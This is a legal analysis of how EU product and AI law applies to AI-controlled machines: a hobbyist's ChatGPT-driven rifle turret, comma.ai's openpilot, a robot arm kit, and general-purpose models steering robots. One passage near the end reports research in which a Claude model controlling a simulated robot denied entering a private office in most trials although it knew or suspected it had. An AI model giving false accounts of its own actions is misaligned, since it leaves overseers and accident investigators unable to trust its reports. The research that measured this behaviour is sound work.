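Article 2(10) of the AI Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, exempts natural persons from the obligations of deployers when they use AI systems in a "purely personal non-professional activity". The exemption adds little, because the Act's definition of deployer already excludes them. Neither provision mentions providers.

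The case for treating a private builder as a provider is fairly simple. The hobbyist has developed an AI system by joining a model to a program and a machine. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use and, unlike placing it on the market, does not require commercial activity. The legislators wrote an exception for private users but not for private builders.

The main counterargument is that a provider must put the system into service "under its own name or trademark". The Machinery Regulation requires a name or trademark only of manufacturers who market their machines, not of those who build for themselves. The AI Act applies the phrase to both, and it is hard to see what it means for a nameless program that nobody else will use. "Supply" also normally involves two people. These points give the private builder a stronger argument under the AI Act than under the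 Machinery Regulation, but they don't settle whether the builder is a provider. The Act's exemption for prototyping before release doesn't settle it either, because a machine that paints the garage is no longer just a prototype.

The answer hardly matters for the paint sprayer. Its AI isn't high-risk, because the sprayer is in none of the categories that need outside assessment, and providers of systems that aren't high-risk have few duties. The answer would matter for a parent who writes a program that reads the family's moods from their faces at dinner. Emotion recognition is on the Act's list of sensitive uses, so from December 2027 a parent who counts as a provider would need a risk management system and technical documentation for the program. Setting up a purchased general chatbot for the same job may not avoid these duties, because Article 25 extends to any "other third party" who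 changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk, and it has no exemption for people who do so privately.

That result seems absurd, and a court would have good reason to read the words about name and trademark as protecting the parent. That protection might not cover someone like STS 3D, who published the machine under a recognisable name. If a builder also earned money from the videos, it would be harder to call the activity purely personal.

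### Cutting off access

Because product law does so little about a private turret, the model supplier's power to close an account looks more important. OpenAI writes in *Our commitment to community safety* that it revokes access when it detects people trying to use its tools to plan or carry out violence. A supplier that runs the model on its own servers can in principle examine the instructions, images and replies, but it cannot see the machine unless the developer sends pictures of it. An order to turn left and start could be meant for a paint sprayer, a camera or a gun, so the supplier mostly has to rely on the developer's description. In this case, the engineer gave an unusually clear sign by talking about being under attack.

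It is uncertain how OpenAI found the turret. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Shuts Down Developer Who Made AI-Powered Gun Turret* reports that the company had viewed the video, but the statement it quotes doesn't mention this. People were sharing the clip by 7 January 2025, and Slashdot's *OpenAI Cuts Off Engineer Who Created ChatGPT-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle*, a post summarising Tangermann's report, dates from 9 January. ZME Science's *Hobbyist builds AI assisted rifle* reports that OpenAI cut off the developer after the videos had gained traction. This is compatible with OpenAI's statement, in which the company says only that it acted before Futurism's inquiry.

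OpenAI responded within days of the video going viral, which is quick by the standards of product recalls. But the rifle had already fired under the model's control, and the public doesn't know how long the connection had existed. If the video alerted OpenAI, a builder who posted nothing might have kept access for much longer. The case is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI can detect such machines from their traffic alone.

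The cut-off also left the most dangerous part, the rifle and its motorized mount, in place. The engineer had the mount working by November, before the video of the voice interface. The cut-off removed at most one way of giving it commands, and the engineer could look for another supplier or a service that resells access to several companies' models. OpenAI's current policy requires platforms to get approval before giving third parties direct access to its models, which may make it easier to trace who is using them.

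None of this works if the model runs on the owner's computer. Gizmodo pointed out that many open-source models could do the same job. Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, the instructions and replies never reach the developer, so it has nothing to monitor and no account to close. It can take down the download page, but existing copies keep working. A licence may forbid use in weapons, but to enforce it the developer would have to learn about the breach and then take the owner to court.

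## Kits sold apart from their software

Hobbyists can buy motors, cameras and small computers from shops and download free software that turns them into a robot arm or a driving assistant. If the hardware and software come separately, each supplier can say that it never sold a finished machine. Comma.ai, a small company in San Diego, sells a driving computer and publishes software for it, but leaves the buyer to combine them. With low-cost robot arms, the designers, shops and model publishers are mostly different people.

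### Fifteen questions about the comma one

In September 2016 comma.ai's founder, George Hotz, presented the comma one, a $999 box for certain Honda and Acura cars. It replaced the rear-view mirror and used the car's own electronic commands to steer, accelerate and brake. Hotz said 750 were already in test cars, according to Robohub's *The delicate balance between brilliance, safety and arrogance* (2016).

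On 27 October the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, wrote to comma.ai. It classed the device as "replacement motor vehicle equipment" and the company as a manufacturer, which put both under federal vehicle safety law. A week earlier, comma.ai had argued that the device only improved on Honda's lane keeping and cruise control, so it should be legal wherever Honda's versions were, and that drivers kept all their responsibilities. NHTSA found this insufficient. *Comma.ai Cancels Comma One Semi-Autonomous Driving Kit* (Crowe, 2016) quotes the regulator's warning that some drivers would very likely use the product "in a manner that exceeds its intended purpose". Under EU law, such use would be reasonably foreseeable misuse.

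NHTSA attached 15 questions, which Tatarevic (2016), in *These Are The 15 Questions That Caused George Hotz to Cancel*, goes through one by one. Among other things, it wanted to know:

- on which roads, at what speeds and in what traffic and weather the car would be safe, and what testing supported the answer;
- what comma.ai had done to make sure that the box did not disturb the car's other functions;
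- what the box would do in a car it did not support;
- whether the company had analysed the effect on federal safety standards, and if not, why not.

The company had to answer under oath by 10 November or face fines of up to $21,000 a day. NHTSA urged it to delay sales until it could ensure safety but did not ban them. Fortune (2016) reported a warning that the agency could ban sales if it found the device defective. Hotz cancelled the product the next day.

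Tatarevic thought that the company could have answered everything in a day. That seems optimistic for the question about the car's other functions, since he notes that comma.ai was sending messages over the car's internal network without checking with Honda. Brad Templeton, a consultant on self-driving cars, took the opposite view in Robohub's *Comma.ai cancels comma-one add-on box after threats from NHTSA* (2016). He argued that such demands favour big companies with compliance departments and are especially hard to meet for a neural network, whose developers can correct an error without knowing how they corrected it. He asked which of two systems should be on the road: one that engineers fully understand, with an incident every 100,000 miles, or one they barely understand, with an incident every 150,000.

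Templeton's dilemma is real, but comma.ai did not yet face it, because nobody outside the company had figures like these. NHTSA was asking for them. It also allowed a small company to admit that it had not done an analysis, although few founders would want to swear to that a few weeks before a launch.

### An empty box and a free download

On 30 November 2016, comma.ai published its driving software, openpilot, with plans for building the hardware around an ordinary smartphone. Hotz "may have outsmarted NHTSA", according to The Truth About Cars' *Bypasses NHTSA, Releases Self-Driving Technology to the Public* (2016). Fortune (2016) wrote that the company had never really been about the hardware and that the release had probably sped up its larger plan.

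NHTSA's enforcement guidance of September 2016 treats automated driving software as vehicle equipment even if owners add it later, so publishing openpilot for free did not obviously exempt it from US law. But the agency does not appear to have ordered a recall or ban of the software since then.

Comma.ai sells the comma four, a small computer with cameras that sticks to the windscreen and cost $799 in early December 2026. It "ships without software installed", and the fine print on the shop page, *comma four*, adds that it can't control a car as delivered. But on the same page, Comma.ai advertises that the device "runs openpilot", fits more than 350 car models and can drive for hours with the help of an attentive driver. When the company launched the device in 2025, it announced that the most commonly installed software was already cached on it, so buyers could set it up without Wi-Fi. If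 the buyer only has to select a program already stored on the device, the hardware and software hardly seem to be sold separately.

The terms in *openpilot Documentation* describe the software as for research purposes only and state "THIS IS NOT A PRODUCT". They also require users to compensate comma.ai for any claims that arise from their use of it. The research-only disclaimer would probably fail if a European court applied the test from the BioSemi case. BioSemi sold its brain-wave recorder to researchers, and all its documents said so, but comma.ai sells to ordinary motorists who want a relaxing drive, and its shop page contradicts the research label.

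The company does consider safety in the design. *Safety*, a page of the same documentation, sets two requirements: the driver must be able to take back control immediately with the brake pedal or the cancel button, and the car must not change its path too fast for the driver to react. At the strongest steering the software allows, the car takes 0.9 seconds to move one metre sideways. At 100 km/h it travels 25 metres in that time, so an inattentive driver could still end up in the next lane. A camera therefore monitors the driver and triggers an alert if they look away or fall asleep.

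Several of NHTSA's questions now have public answers. According to *comma support*, the device works only as a dashboard camera in a car it doesn't recognise, and openpilot may fail in heavy rain, on sharp curves and near roadworks. *Limitations* warns that it may not steer around stopped vehicles, pedestrians or children. The answers are weakest on evidence. Comma.ai describes its tests, including a cupboard in which ten devices continuously replay recorded drives, and says it develops openpilot "in good faith" to meet federal standards, but this is less than the sworn account of testing that NHTSA requested in 2016.

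### What the crash data can show

In June 2021 NHTSA ordered about a hundred companies to report crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. The service list of its *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) names comma.ai and Hotz alongside Ford and Tesla. The companies had to report a serious crash within a day of learning about it if the system had been active at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. An amendment in June 2025 extended the deadline to five days.

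The resulting figures can't show whether openpilot is safer than its competitors. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that companies don't have to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles travel, and that a maker whose cars transmit data automatically will learn of more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain. Comma.ai's devices upload driving data unless the owner turns this off, so the company may learn of crashes that some carmakers would miss.

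Comma.ai says that by 2025 its users had driven more than 100 million miles with a device running openpilot, and that the software was in control for about 56 per cent of them. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so one would expect about 0.7 deaths in 56 million miles of average driving. Even a record with no deaths over that distance would prove little about the risk of fatal crashes. Comma.ai also advertises a top rating from Consumer Reports, but the magazine gave it to an older device in 2020 and assessed how the system drove and kept drivers attentive, not how often its users crashed.

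### A robot arm from many suppliers

Comma.ai designs the hardware, writes the software and lists the cars that work with both. The suppliers of the SO-101, a desktop robot arm, don't have that overview. The Robot Studio, a small robotics company, designed the arm with Hugging Face, which hosts a large public collection of AI models. They published 3D-printing files, a parts list and assembly instructions. The parts for one arm, including six small motors, cost little more than a hundred dollars. A builder can print the frame and buy the motors, or order a complete kit or a finished arm online.

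The software is LeRobot, Hugging Face's free robotics library. The builder typically moves a second arm by hand while the first copies it, and LeRobot records the camera images and joint positions. After a few dozen demonstrations, the builder trains a control model on the recordings. They can also adapt a published model to their arm, such as SmolVLA, Hugging Face's small vision-language-action model.

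Hugging Face presents LeRobot as a way to make robotics accessible to more people, and doesn't tie it to any task. The Apache 2.0 licence covers the library and the arm's design. It provides them as is, without any warranty of fitness for a particular purpose, and makes users responsible for judging whether their use is appropriate. These terms resemble comma.ai's disclaimer, but here nobody contradicts them by advertising what the finished machine will do. The person who records the demonstrations decides what it will do, at home, perhaps months after buying the motors.

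### Whether a bag of parts is machinery

The European Union's Machinery Regulation defines machinery as an assembly of parts "joined together for a specific application", and partly completed machinery as an assembly that still has to be built into a machine. How the Regulation classifies an arm kit therefore depends on how complete the kit is and how the shop describes it.

| What the shop sells | Likely status |
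|---|---|
| Motors, screws and a control board, with the frame left to the buyer's printer | Neither |
| All the parts for one arm, with no task named | Probably neither |
| All the parts for one arm, advertised for sorting toy bricks | Machinery, if a court treats a complete kit as an assembly |
| Finished arm for sorting toy bricks, with software to download | Machinery |
| Finished arm, sold only for building into other machines | Partly completed machinery |

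A court would have good reason to judge the third kit by what the buyer ends up with after following the instructions. On a literal reading, this kit is not machinery either, because nobody has joined its parts together. That reading would let a company sell a garden shredder without a CE mark by leaving customers to tighten the last bolts.

The second kit is harder to classify, and assembling it before sale would not help much. A desktop arm that can learn many tasks has no specific application, so it doesn't fit the definition of machinery. "Learning robotics" is not a well-defined operation of the arm, though one could call it the arm's application. The arm doesn't fit the definition of partly completed machinery either, because its buyer won't build it into anything. The legislators seem to have assumed that any machine without a task would be built into a larger one. A shop may therefore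 avoid a manufacturer's duties by not naming a useful task for the kit, even though it would take on those duties if it sold the same parts for a named one.

Comma.ai's device is outside the Machinery Regulation for another reason: the regulation excludes parts and equipment for motor vehicles that fall under the EU's vehicle-approval rules. Whether someone may drive a car with such a device depends on national law. In Germany, for example, a car's operating permit lapses if a modification is likely to endanger other road users.

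### The General Product Safety Regulation

Regulation (EU) 2023/988, the General Product Safety Regulation, fills part of the gap. Since 13 December 2024, it has applied to consumer products as far as no more specific EU safety law covers their risks. It covers any item that a business supplies for consumers, or that consumers are likely to use even if the business meant it for others. A kit of motors and plastic parts qualifies, whether or not it is also machinery. A shop can't avoid the regulation by labelling the kit "for developers" if it is foreseeable that teenagers and hobbyists will buy it.

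The company that sells the kit under its own name must ensure that it is safe, meaning that normal or foreseeable use poses no more than minimal, acceptable risks. It must carry out an internal risk analysis, keep technical documentation for ten years and provide safety information. A company outside the EU also needs a responsible person in the EU. This regulation does not require a CE mark or a notified body.

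Article 6 lists what the analysis should consider, and two of its points apply well to kits. These are the assembly instructions and the effect of other items likely to be used with the product, including items that aren't built into it but are meant to determine, change or complete how it works. A downloaded control model closely fits that description. The kit's seller therefore has to account for the arm's movement when assessing it, even though the buyer chooses which model to install.

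The assessment is manageable for an arm of this size. The stronger motors for the SO-101 deliver a torque of about 3 newton metres. At the end of a 30-centimetre arm, that produces a force of about 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water. The seller can assume that any model might swing the arm at full speed in any direction, and check whether that could hurt a child's eye or trap a finger. The seller can't check everything the gripper might hold, so it is probably sensible to warn against blades and hot liquids and to supply a power switch within the user's reach.

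The same article could matter for the comma four, which comma.ai also ships abroad. If the company offers the device to consumers in the EU and the vehicle rules don't cover all of its risks, the safety analysis would have to include openpilot, wherever the buyer got the software.

The General Product Safety Regulation is much less useful against people who publish designs and models. It applies to products supplied in the course of a commercial activity, and a free file from a university group is not clearly a product or supplied commercially. As under machinery law, consumers who modify a product for their own use don't become manufacturers.

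### The AI Act's exemptions for open-source software

The AI Act has three separate exemptions for people who publish AI under a free and open-source licence:

- Article 2(12) takes open-source AI systems out of the Act. It does not apply if someone places the system on the market or puts it into service as a high-risk system, or if the Act's bans (Article 5) or transparency duties (Article 50) cover it.
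- Article 53(2) frees the provider of an open general-purpose model from writing technical documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on the model. The provider must publish the weights and information about the architecture and use. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, and the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, the most capable class.
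- Article 25(4) frees suppliers of open-source tools and components from the written agreement with the provider of a high-risk system, but not suppliers of general-purpose models.

The Digital Omnibus, by which the European Parliament and Council amended the Act in July 2026, left the first two exemptions unchanged.

The first exemption covers LeRobot when it runs a hobbyist's robot arm. The arm isn't high-risk, because robot arms aren't among the machines that need outside assessment, so the Act mostly doesn't apply to the published program. SmolVLA is probably not a general-purpose model, since it is small and mainly outputs movements for robot arms. If so, its publisher wouldn't have to sign an agreement under Article 25(4) if someone built it into a high-risk toy. A company that published a large language model used in the same toy would have to sign one, although it would know even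 less about how the toy moves.

Openpilot's licence fits the open-source exemption in Article 2(12), but its business model could disqualify it. Under recital 103, developers who sell an AI component or otherwise make money from it should not benefit from the open-source exceptions. This includes charging for services around the component and using personal data for anything beyond security, compatibility or interoperability. Comma.ai sells a subscription for its devices and trains its models on the data that openpilot uploads. A recital can't override an article, but a court would probably use this one to interpret Article 2(12).

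The answer makes little difference for openpilot. Most of the Act's high-risk rules do not apply to cars or machines, and if the software is not high-risk, comma.ai has few duties under the Act even without the exemption.

The research label could also weaken a claim that the software is open-source. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a licence that allows only research use is not free and open-source. Openpilot avoids this problem because its MIT licence permits any use, and the sentence about research is only a notice beside it. But this makes the notice less convincing as a limit on the software's purpose, because a developer can hardly tell one authority that everyone may use the software for anything and another that it is only for research.

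### Evasion or open research

The charge that comma.ai split its product to escape responsibility has considerable support. The company published the code a month after cancelling the box, and it still recommends one program for its hardware. Its defenders can point out that publication lets outsiders read and test the code that limits steering and braking, which they can't do with most carmakers' systems. That is a real benefit, but comma.ai could publish the code and still deliver the device with the software installed. For research, selling the device without software adds only the freedom to choose another version, and buyers would have that anyway if they could replace the installed program.

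Comma.ai also has more control over these other versions than its disclaimers suggest. Developers who change the safety code may not use the openpilot name and must keep all the safety tests. If they break these rules or disable driver monitoring, comma.ai bans them and their users from its servers. A ban doesn't replace a recall, because the banned version can still steer a car, but it is a kind of supervision one would expect from a manufacturer.

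The charge is much weaker against the arm's designers. If The Robot Studio had to certify every arm printed from its files, it would be responsible for the quality of printers it doesn't control and for uses it doesn't know about. It would probably stop publishing the files, and students would lose a cheap way to learn robot control. The Machinery Regulation's exclusion for laboratory machines wouldn't cover an arm that a student builds at home.

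Visitors to that bedroom may still get hurt, and if components were generally exempt, those visitors would have only the seller's risk analysis and whatever they can claim under the liability rules. It would be fairer to look at who brings the parts together. A buyer who gets motors from a shop and finds a model elsewhere has made the machine. But if the shop adds a memory card with a brick-sorting model and a page of instructions, it has chosen the application and should have to assess the whole arm, even if the buyer inserts the card.

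## A robot dog run with an off-the-shelf model, and what the model's supplier owes

The supplier of a general-purpose model may know nothing about the machine a customer connects to it, whereas a shop that sells a robot kit at least knows that its customers want a robot. How far this excuses the supplier depends on how easily people can connect the model to a machine and whether the supplier could have expected them to. Much of the evidence comes from the suppliers' own staff.

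### Eight employees and a beach ball

In August 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, asked eight of its researchers and engineers to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball. None of them had much experience with robots. According to Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), the organisers divided them at random into two teams of four and let only one team use Claude. The robots were off-the-shelf Unitree Go2s.

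The day had three phases. The teams first steered the robot with the manufacturer's handheld controller. They then had to connect their own computers, read data from the robot's camera and lidar (a laser sensor that measures distances), and write a program to steer the robot. Finally, the robot had to find and fetch the ball without anyone steering it.

The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot, which can be done in several ways. Some of the online advice about this is wrong, and it led the team without Claude to discard the easiest method. That team had no connection by lunch and eventually needed a hint from the organisers. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself.

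The experiment is weak evidence of how much Claude helps, because there were only two teams and all the participants normally used Claude every day, so one team was working without a familiar tool. But it shows that four people who were not robotics experts could, within a day, control a commercial robot with a program largely written by a general-purpose model.

The team with Claude nearly caused an accident when it told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off before it hit anyone. The team had chosen the speed and duration, and Claude had written most of the program. In a workplace, an inspector would want to know why nothing in that program stopped the robot before it reached the table, and who should have foreseen the problem.

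### A laptop, a cable and a prompt

In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated the programming tasks in June 2026 with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, working alone. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first prompt, approved the model's commands and told it when to start the next task. Both human teams had completed four of the tasks, which took 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without it. The model took 9 minutes and 35 seconds on the same four, but it still couldn't push the ball back to the start in a controlled way.

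Claude Opus 4.1, the model that had helped the first team, could not connect to the robot by itself. Ilie and colleagues attribute the progress to general improvements in the models, since Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve their robotics skills.

An integrator normally writes the adapter between model and machine, and so decides much of what the machine can do. Much of the law assumes this, but in the rerun the model wrote the adapter. The researcher still started the robot, and a company in that position would have an integrator's legal duties, but it might understand very little of the code it had approved. If a legislator made suppliers responsible only for uses that need no "significant technical modification", as the ban on "nudify" apps does, a supplier would struggle to argue that plugging in a cable counts as such a modification.

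### Scores that go out of date in months

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) reported in July 2026 that language models controlling a simulated arm directly completed between 0 and 5.5 per cent of their tasks. By September, *An Unexpected Robot Policy* had reported that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22.48 per cent of 2,100 simulated trials on a different and broader set of tasks. This put it ahead of all 40 robot-trained systems on the public leaderboard. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 per cent with the same connection to the robot. Astra's success rate on precise work was only 4 per cent, and in separate tests on real robots, unsafe actions damaged equipment.

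Some results on real hardware have been better. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, a post for the data company Toloka, Toropov (2026) reports that Astra succeeded in 90 per cent of attempts at an object-selection test with a two-armed robot, compared with 30 per cent for a conventional control program. Each attempt with Astra cost about $5.

The most recent results are for humanoids. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks on a simulated robot and could keep the notes and code it wrote. GPT-6.2 Astra then succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Every model could walk the robot to a goal, and most could play a tune on a toy piano. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes landed in the rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.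 Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) now ranks two language models above every dedicated robot system in the company's index.

There are good reasons to doubt that such models will soon run a production line unaided. O'Shei (2026) objects in *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains* that simulation scores often don't hold up in practice and that factories cannot accept the delays and connection failures of a remote data centre. Berman and colleagues paused their simulator while the models computed. They estimate that balancing a legged robot in real time takes about 83 commands a second, whereas the models produced fewer than one. But an arm bolted to a table doesn't need to balance, and they consider it a plausible use already, for instance in laboratories and light manufacturing.

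### What the suppliers could foresee

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026 and advertised its skill at operating computers and making 3D models. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that the following week an OpenAI robotics employee published the results of having Astra paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm. O’Shei, citing Fortune, reports that the company disbanded its robotics team in November, betting that general models could do the job. Given this history, OpenAI can't plausibly claim that it never considered its model's use in robots. Neither can Anthropic, which wrote after the first robot-dog experiment that models capable of operating unfamiliar hardware were coming soon.

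A December 2026 study makes it harder for a supplier to argue that expecting robots in general is different from expecting a particular accident. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, once through written questions and once in control of a simulated robot. The models almost always behaved well in the written test. When controlling the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

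The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so nobody should expect a household robot to do this three times in ten. But after this result, a supplier can foresee that a model which gives the right answer about knives and children in a chat may still hand over the knife because it has misread its surroundings. In another result, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 simulations although it knew or suspected that it had. An integrator investigating an accident would therefore be unwise to use the model's own account as the record of what a robot did.

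Under the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, however, this knowledge creates almost no duties for the supplier of a bare model. Both laws require AI system providers and machine manufacturers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, and the supplier is neither. An integrator must do more about these dangers as they become better known.

### The documents a robot builder can expect

Article 53 of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to have a copyright policy, publish a summary of its training data and keep technical documentation for the authorities. It must also give documentation to downstream providers, meaning companies that intend to build the model into an AI system. The European Commission explains in its published answers on these rules that model providers must supply this documentation without waiting for a request.

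Annex XII lists the minimum contents. One item, required "where applicable", is how the model interacts, or can interact, with hardware or software outside the model. Of the basic duties, this comes closest to covering physical control. A supplier could satisfy it by describing how tool calls work, without mentioning motors. The table compares the list with what the integrator of a robot cell would want to know.

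| Information | Must the integrator receive it? |
|---|---|
| Tasks the supplier intends the model to perform | Yes |
| Acceptable use policy | Yes |
| Format and maximum size of inputs and outputs | Yes |
| How the model works with outside hardware | Yes, where applicable |
| Limitations, such as misjudging distances | Yes, but only as part of a general understanding of the model |
| Results of the supplier's evaluations | Not expressly; they belong in the file for the authorities |
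| Longest response time | Not expressly |
| Warning before the model changes | No, although the supplier must keep the documents up to date |

The first row is odd because the Act defines intended purpose only for AI systems, not for models. But a supplier must still state which tasks its model is for, and a court could use that statement as evidence. A supplier that wrote "coding and analysis" could argue more convincingly that it did not intend the model for robots, though this argument would be weaker if its employees were publishing robot videos in the same month.

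The documentation also only has to help the downstream provider meet its obligations under the AI Act. Since the July 2026 amendment, the integrator of a robot arm has had few such obligations, and its serious ones come from the Machinery Regulation. Article 53 does not oblige the supplier to provide what the integrator needs for a machinery risk assessment, and Article 25 does not entitle the integrator to a written agreement with the supplier.

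Suppliers outside the EU can avoid even these duties by clearly and unequivocally excluding use of their models in the EU. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), a robot maker that still builds such a model into a product and sells it in the EU becomes the provider of the model. The robot maker would then have to document a training process that it had never seen.

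### Extra duties for the most capable models

The AI Act has a stricter class for models with systemic risk, the kind of risk that comes with the most advanced capabilities and can spread widely through the products built on them. A model belongs to this class if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model. Under Article 55 the provider must then:

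- evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests in which people try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- track, document and report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attacks.

Article 55 doesn't mention robots, but Recital 110 lists the capacity to control physical systems among its examples of possible systemic risks. The example appears next to interference with critical infrastructure, which suggests that the legislators were thinking more of power stations than of robotic packing cells. One robot arm injuring one worker is hardly a systemic risk, but a fault in a model that runs 10,000 arms might be, because the definition covers foreseeable harm to public safety that can spread "at scale across the value chain".

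The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out concrete steps for meeting these duties. Its safety chapter always requires signatories to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code lists the ability to control physical systems only in an appendix, among the capabilities that can give rise to systemic risks. A signatory can therefore follow the code without testing its model on a robot, unless its own analysis identifies robots as a source of systemic risk.

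Of the supplier's duties, reporting serious incidents is probably the most relevant to an ordinary robot accident. According to the European Commission, a serious incident is any incident or malfunction of a model that directly or indirectly leads to one of the events the AI Act lists for AI systems, which include death and serious harm to health. If a model with systemic risk returned a wrong position and the robot arm crushed someone's hand, the model's supplier would have to report this to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. The duty applies even though the arm itself isn't high-risk. But the supplier has to learn of the accident first, and the AI Act does not clearly require the owner of an ordinary robot arm to inform the supplier.

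### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could only begin enforcing them a year later. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a supplier to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Suppliers of models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission does not appear to have announced a fine by early December 2026.

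Suppliers can show compliance by following the code or in some other adequate way. If they follow the code, the Commission focuses on whether they keep the code's commitments. The code barely covers robots, so the Commission's supervision probably won't cover them much either. Under Article 89, an integrator that receives useless documentation can complain to the AI Office as a downstream provider, but the article gives no such right to an injured worker.

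### One third of the original training

Many robot companies fine-tune a general-purpose model, training it further on recordings of robots at work. Anyone who changes a model enough becomes the provider of a new one. The AI Act doesn't specify how much change is enough, so the Commission's guidelines give two thresholds, both measured in the number of computing operations used for training.

As a rule of thumb, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A company that modifies a model normally becomes its provider only if the modification used more than a third of the original training operations. The European Commission repeats both figures in its published answers, and no revised version of the guidelines appears to have replaced them.

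Suppose that training a model took 6 × 10²⁵ operations, and that a robot company fine-tunes it with 10²¹ operations on its own recordings.

Threshold: (6 × 10²⁵) ÷ 3 = 2 × 10²⁵

Distance below the threshold: (2 × 10²⁵) ÷ 10²¹ = 20,000

The company is below the threshold by a factor of 20,000. Suppose the model has a trillion parameters, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a small piece of text or image), and a robot's recordings yield 1,000 tokens a second. The company has then used about 46 hours of recordings, and it would need more than 100 years of them to reach the threshold in a single pass.

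Suppliers often keep their training figures secret. If the robot company can neither find out nor estimate how much compute the original model was trained with, a fixed threshold applies. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, and the company's own training compute is less than 1/3,000 of that. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10²³, and the company's compute is about 1/33 of that.

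The European Commission chose a relative threshold so that the rule would treat large and small models alike, and it acknowledges that few modifications may reach the threshold today. But computing effort is a poor measure of how much a modification changes what a robot can do. A few dozen demonstrations can teach a small model a new movement task, and the fine-tuned model may do things with an arm that the original could not. The guidelines leave some room for this, because the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third figure is only an indication. In its published answers, however, the Commission presents the figure as the rule, and most companies will rely on that.

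This leaves a gap in the documentation. Suppose a company fine-tunes a language model for robots and sells it, without any hardware, to small robot makers. The original supplier has to document the original model. The fine-tuning company is not the provider of a new model, so Article 53 does not require it to give the robot makers anything, even though it knows what they most need to know, which is which robots and movements the fine-tuning recordings covered. If it did become a provider, its duties would cover only its own modification, so the burden would hardly be excessive.

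According to a footnote in the guidelines, however, who counts as the modifier may depend on who controls the weights, for example when a customer fine-tunes a model through the supplier's own service. If the supplier counts as the modifier, the robot training becomes part of the lifecycle of the supplier's own model, and the supplier would have to update the model's documentation to cover it.

### Models that output only movements

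Some developers train a model to output only movements. By the Commission's rule of thumb, such a model isn't general-purpose, however large it is, because it generates neither language nor pictures. The guidelines list a model for chess or video games and a model for modelling physical systems as examples outside the rules, even if training took 10²⁴ operations.

But this is only an indication, and a model that fails it can still qualify if it shows significant generality and performs a wide range of distinct tasks. Whether it does depends on what counts as a task. A good movement model can do hundreds of tasks if folding shirts, wiring a plug and stacking crates count as three, but it resembles the chess program if they all count as the single task of moving an arm. The European Commission's reason for focusing on language favours the second reading. It says that language lets a model communicate,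 store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output gives such a wide range of abilities. Most movement-only models are therefore probably outside the rules.

Whether the supplier has duties as a model provider can depend on how the model was developed. The guidelines treat everything a provider does to its model after the main training run as further development of the same model. Google built Gemini Robotics, which outputs movements, on Gemini, so on this reading its robot training would be a later stage in developing a general-purpose model. A start-up that trained a similar system from scratch would probably have no duties as a model provider.

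A model's design can also affect whether it meets the rule of thumb. World action models, such as the DreamZero model described in *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), predict future video along with the robot's movements. A large model of this type could meet the rule if it can generate video from a written instruction, while a competitor that controlled the same arm without predicting video would not. This difference is unrelated to the danger to people near the arm.

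Somewhat perversely, the supplier of a chatbot must give robot builders some documentation even if it has never thought about robots, while a company that makes a model only for robots may not have to give them any under the AI Act. The Machinery Regulation covers that company's software only if it is meant to perform a safety function.

### What suppliers tell robot builders

Google addresses robot builders most directly. In its developer guide to Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a 2025 model that interprets camera images and plans a robot's actions, Google told developers they were responsible for keeping the robot's surroundings safe, because generative models make mistakes and robots can cause damage. Google offered this model to developers generally but gave only selected partners access to the version that outputs movements.

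A warning of this kind states who is responsible but gives the integrator no figures for calculating, for example, how far a scanner must be from a robot arm. Because Google has published a guide for robot builders, it also cannot argue that robots are outside this model's purpose, as it might for an ordinary chatbot.

OpenAI's usage policies list forbidden uses, such as weapons, but don't describe what a model does well or badly with a robot.

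Anthropic's most useful information for robot builders is in its research posts. Berman and colleagues report that a model's score depends as much on the robot's body and the control method as on the model, and that models mostly fail when they have to control the joints directly. Bhamidipaty and colleagues warn that text-only tests can make a model look much safer than it will be in a robot. An integrator should know this before choosing a model. But the posts are addressed to no one in particular, and they don't commit Anthropic to testing its next model the same way.

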